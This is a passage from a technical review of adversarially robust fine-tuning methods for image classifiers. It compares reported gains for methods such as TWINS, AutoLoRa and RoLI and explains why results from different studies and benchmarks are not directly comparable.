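| Non-expansive fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues | No | Last 8 blocks | 0.72 | One vector per layer | Last 8 blocks, both frozen | +0.1 / +11.4 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, Hua and colleagues | Yes | All weights | 7.92 | None | Clean fine-tuning | −8.1 / +53.6 |
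| Adversarial linear probe, Hua and colleagues | Yes | Head | 7.92 | None, saves memory | Adversarial fine-tuning | −3.0 / −8.4 |
| Adapters, Hua and colleagues | Yes | Adapters and head | 7.92 | None, saves memory | Adversarial fine-tuning | −3.5 / −1.4 |
| LoRA, Hua and colleagues | Yes | Low-rank matrices and head | 7.92 | None, saves memory | Adversarial fine-tuning | −3.0 / −1.0 |
| Bias tuning, Hua and colleagues | Yes | Biases and head | 7.92 | None, saves memory | Adversarial fine-tuning | −1.9 / +0.1 |
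| Prompts, Hua and colleagues | Yes | Prompts and head | 7.92 | None, saves memory | Adversarial fine-tuning | −2.8 / −0.7 |
| RoLI, Hua and colleagues | Yes | Head, then all weights | 15.84 | None | Adversarial fine-tuning | +3.2 / +2.6 |
| TWINS, Liu and colleagues | Yes | All weights | 7.92 | Second set of normalization layers | Adversarial fine-tuning | +1.5 / +1.4 |
| AutoLoRa, Xu and colleagues | Yes | All weights and a LoRA branch | 8.64 | 4.9% more weights, second set of activations | TRADES-type fine-tuning | +2.5 / +1.7 |
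| Epsilon-scheduling, *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* | After the first quarter | All weights | 6.12 | None | Fixed budget | +2.3 / −5.7 |

The papers measure robust accuracy with a form of PGD at a perturbation bound of 8/255, except the epsilon-scheduling paper, which uses 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues run 20 attack steps, Chen and colleagues run 100, and the rest run 10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the gains in robust accuracy shrink to about 1.0 point for TWINS and 1.1 points for AutoLoRa.

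AutoLoRa needs one more pass per image than TWINS because it also trains on the clean image. Its TRADES-type baseline does too, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* notes that existing implementations of TRADES keep both forward passes in memory. The figure for epsilon-scheduling assumes the code skips the attack while the perturbation budget is zero.

### Why rows from different papers cannot be ranked

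Non-expansive fine-tuning and TWINS were measured against different baselines, so their gains don't show which method is better. Non-expansive fine-tuning gained 11.4 points over a network with 18.54% robust accuracy, while TWINS gained 1.4 points over networks that had already undergone adversarial fine-tuning.

Absolute accuracies are also hard to compare. Hua and colleagues list RoLI's average results of 84.01% clean and 46.25% PGD-10 accuracy beside published results of 74.38% and 36.41% for TWINS and 69.62% and 39.32% for AutoLoRa. But they tested RoLI on Swin-B, a transformer with 80 to 90 million parameters, while the TWINS and AutoLoRa results came from ResNet-50, which has 25 to 30 million. Plain adversarial fine-tuning of Swin-B with a random head already reached 76.28% and 40.04%, higher than TWINS and AutoLoRa on both measures. More than a third of RoLI's lead over TWINS in robust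 accuracy was therefore present without RoLI.

TWINS also refers to different methods in different papers. Liu and colleagues tested it with the standard adversarial loss and with TRADES. Hua and colleagues cite the version with the standard loss, but the results in the AutoLoRa paper are close to those of the TRADES version, especially on the CIFAR datasets. The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, for ResNet-50.

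| New task | Standard loss, Liu and colleagues (%) | TRADES, Liu and colleagues (%) | TWINS in the comparison by Xu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.24 / 49.81 | 86.61 / 51.71 | 86.50 / 51.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.72 / 26.73 | 66.72 / 28.29 | 65.52 / 28.37 |
| Caltech-256 | 76.86 / 43.69 | 71.12 / 41.77 | 69.41 / 42.27 |
| CUB-200 | 68.09 / 22.33 | 60.72 / 22.68 | 63.58 / 23.71 |
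| Stanford Dogs | 64.98 / 14.37 | 60.58 / 13.36 | 63.64 / 14.41 |

How AutoLoRa compares with TWINS depends on which paper's results are used. AutoLoRa's average clean accuracy on these datasets is almost equal to that of TWINS in the AutoLoRa paper, but well below it in the RoLI paper.

Studies that name the same dataset do not always use the same data. For Caltech-256, Hua and colleagues trained on 14,649 images, and Liu and colleagues trained on 90% of 30,607, or about 27,500. Xu and colleagues report 38,550 training images, which is more than the 30,607 that Liu and colleagues give for the whole dataset.

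The methods were also tested at different perturbation budgets. On Caltech-256, RoLI has 70.4% AutoAttack accuracy at a budget of 4/255, while TWINS has 43.69% at 8/255. With both methods tested under PGD-10 at 8/255, the gap shrinks from 27 points to 7.

Checkpoint selection also differs. Hua and colleagues chose the best epoch using validation images, while Xu and colleagues used the test images. Liu and colleagues' main PGD-10 results match their last-epoch results on four of five datasets, which puts TWINS at a disadvantage wherever robust overfitting occurred.

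Even a baseline run with the same settings can give different results in different studies. Xu and colleagues repeated TRADES-type fine-tuning of a robust ResNet-50 with Liu and colleagues' settings. On the five shared datasets, their AutoAttack results differ by 0.7 to 1.9 points, 1.2 on average. The average difference is as large as AutoLoRa's average gain over TWINS with the same backbone. A gain of this size can be meaningful within one study, but it is weak evidence that one method is better than another when the two were tested in different studies.

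### Benchmarks with a single setup

A shared setup removes many of these problems. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a large example, combining 40 backbones, two adversarial losses and three ways of fine-tuning on six datasets, for 1,440 trained configurations. The datasets are small, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, and cover objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite photographs.

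All training used a 10-step attack at 4/255. The tests covered clean images, attacks under three norms (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1), and common corruptions such as noise and blur. Every configuration had its own 140-minute hyperparameter search to reduce the effect of poor tuning, for a total of 3,360 hours. The resulting settings are public for others to use as a starting point. A fixed time limit reflects the limits users face, but it allows fewer trials for slower networks.

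The three ways of fine-tuning were full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5 epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. The benchmark's sum score adds up accuracy over the six datasets and five kinds of test. Dividing it by 30 gives the average accuracy of the best configuration for each:

| Fine-tuning | Passes per image | Best average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, 50 epochs | 550 | 66 |
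| All weights, 5 epochs | 55 | 41 |
| Head only, 50 epochs | 550 | 43 |

The pass counts are for the standard adversarial loss, and TRADES adds one pass per epoch. Long full fine-tuning was far better than the linear probe or short full fine-tuning. The linear probe used ten times as many passes as short full fine-tuning but beat it by only two points.

The paper recommends the 50-epoch linear probe as a low-compute way to choose a backbone and loss, because its results correlated best with those of long full fine-tuning. By the unit count, however, the probe saves only about 9% of the compute in each run. The 5-epoch runs may suit a user short of time better, even if they predict the final ranking less reliably.

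TRADES generally did better than the standard loss, especially in larger networks, but the two were about equal for transformers. Larger networks also did better overall, but a small hybrid of convolution and attention, with 5 to 10 million parameters, ranked 18th of 80 after long full fine-tuning. It averaged 53% accuracy, compared with 66% for the top-ranked model, a convolutional network roughly ten times its size.

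On five of the six datasets, the best configuration with a robust backbone used a different loss in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The paper treats this as evidence for switching losses and gives a p-value of 0.041. But all five robust backbones had been pretrained with the standard loss, so switching always meant changing to TRADES, which was the better loss overall. The evidence is also weaker than a p-value of 0.041 would imply, since if both losses were equally likely to win on each dataset, switching would win on at least five of the six 11% of the time.

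The top-ranked backbone in the benchmark was an ordinary one pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than the 1,000-class ImageNet used for all the robust backbones. Its advantage may therefore come from more data rather than from ordinary pretraining. The ranking also gives clean images and corruptions the same weight as each kind of attack, so it does not measure adversarial robustness alone. The benchmark does not include clean fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA, TWINS, AutoLoRa or RoLI.

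*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* compares adapters and LoRA with full fine-tuning and linear probing, using 231 models and about 2,100 measurements of adversarial robustness. All the models started from an ordinary ViT-B and were fine-tuned on clean data. How far clean accuracy could rise before robustness fell depended on the task. Robustness stayed fairly stable over the last two points of clean accuracy gained on CIFAR-10, but fell sharply over the last ten on Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs.

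The same study also tested models on kinds of images they had not been fine-tuned on, such as photographs for a model fine-tuned on sketches. Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on these images (about 73%) and linear probing the lowest (about 61%). Accuracy on unfamiliar images levelled off during training, while accuracy under attack peaked and then fell, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other. The paper proposes applying its evaluation framework to adversarially trained models next.
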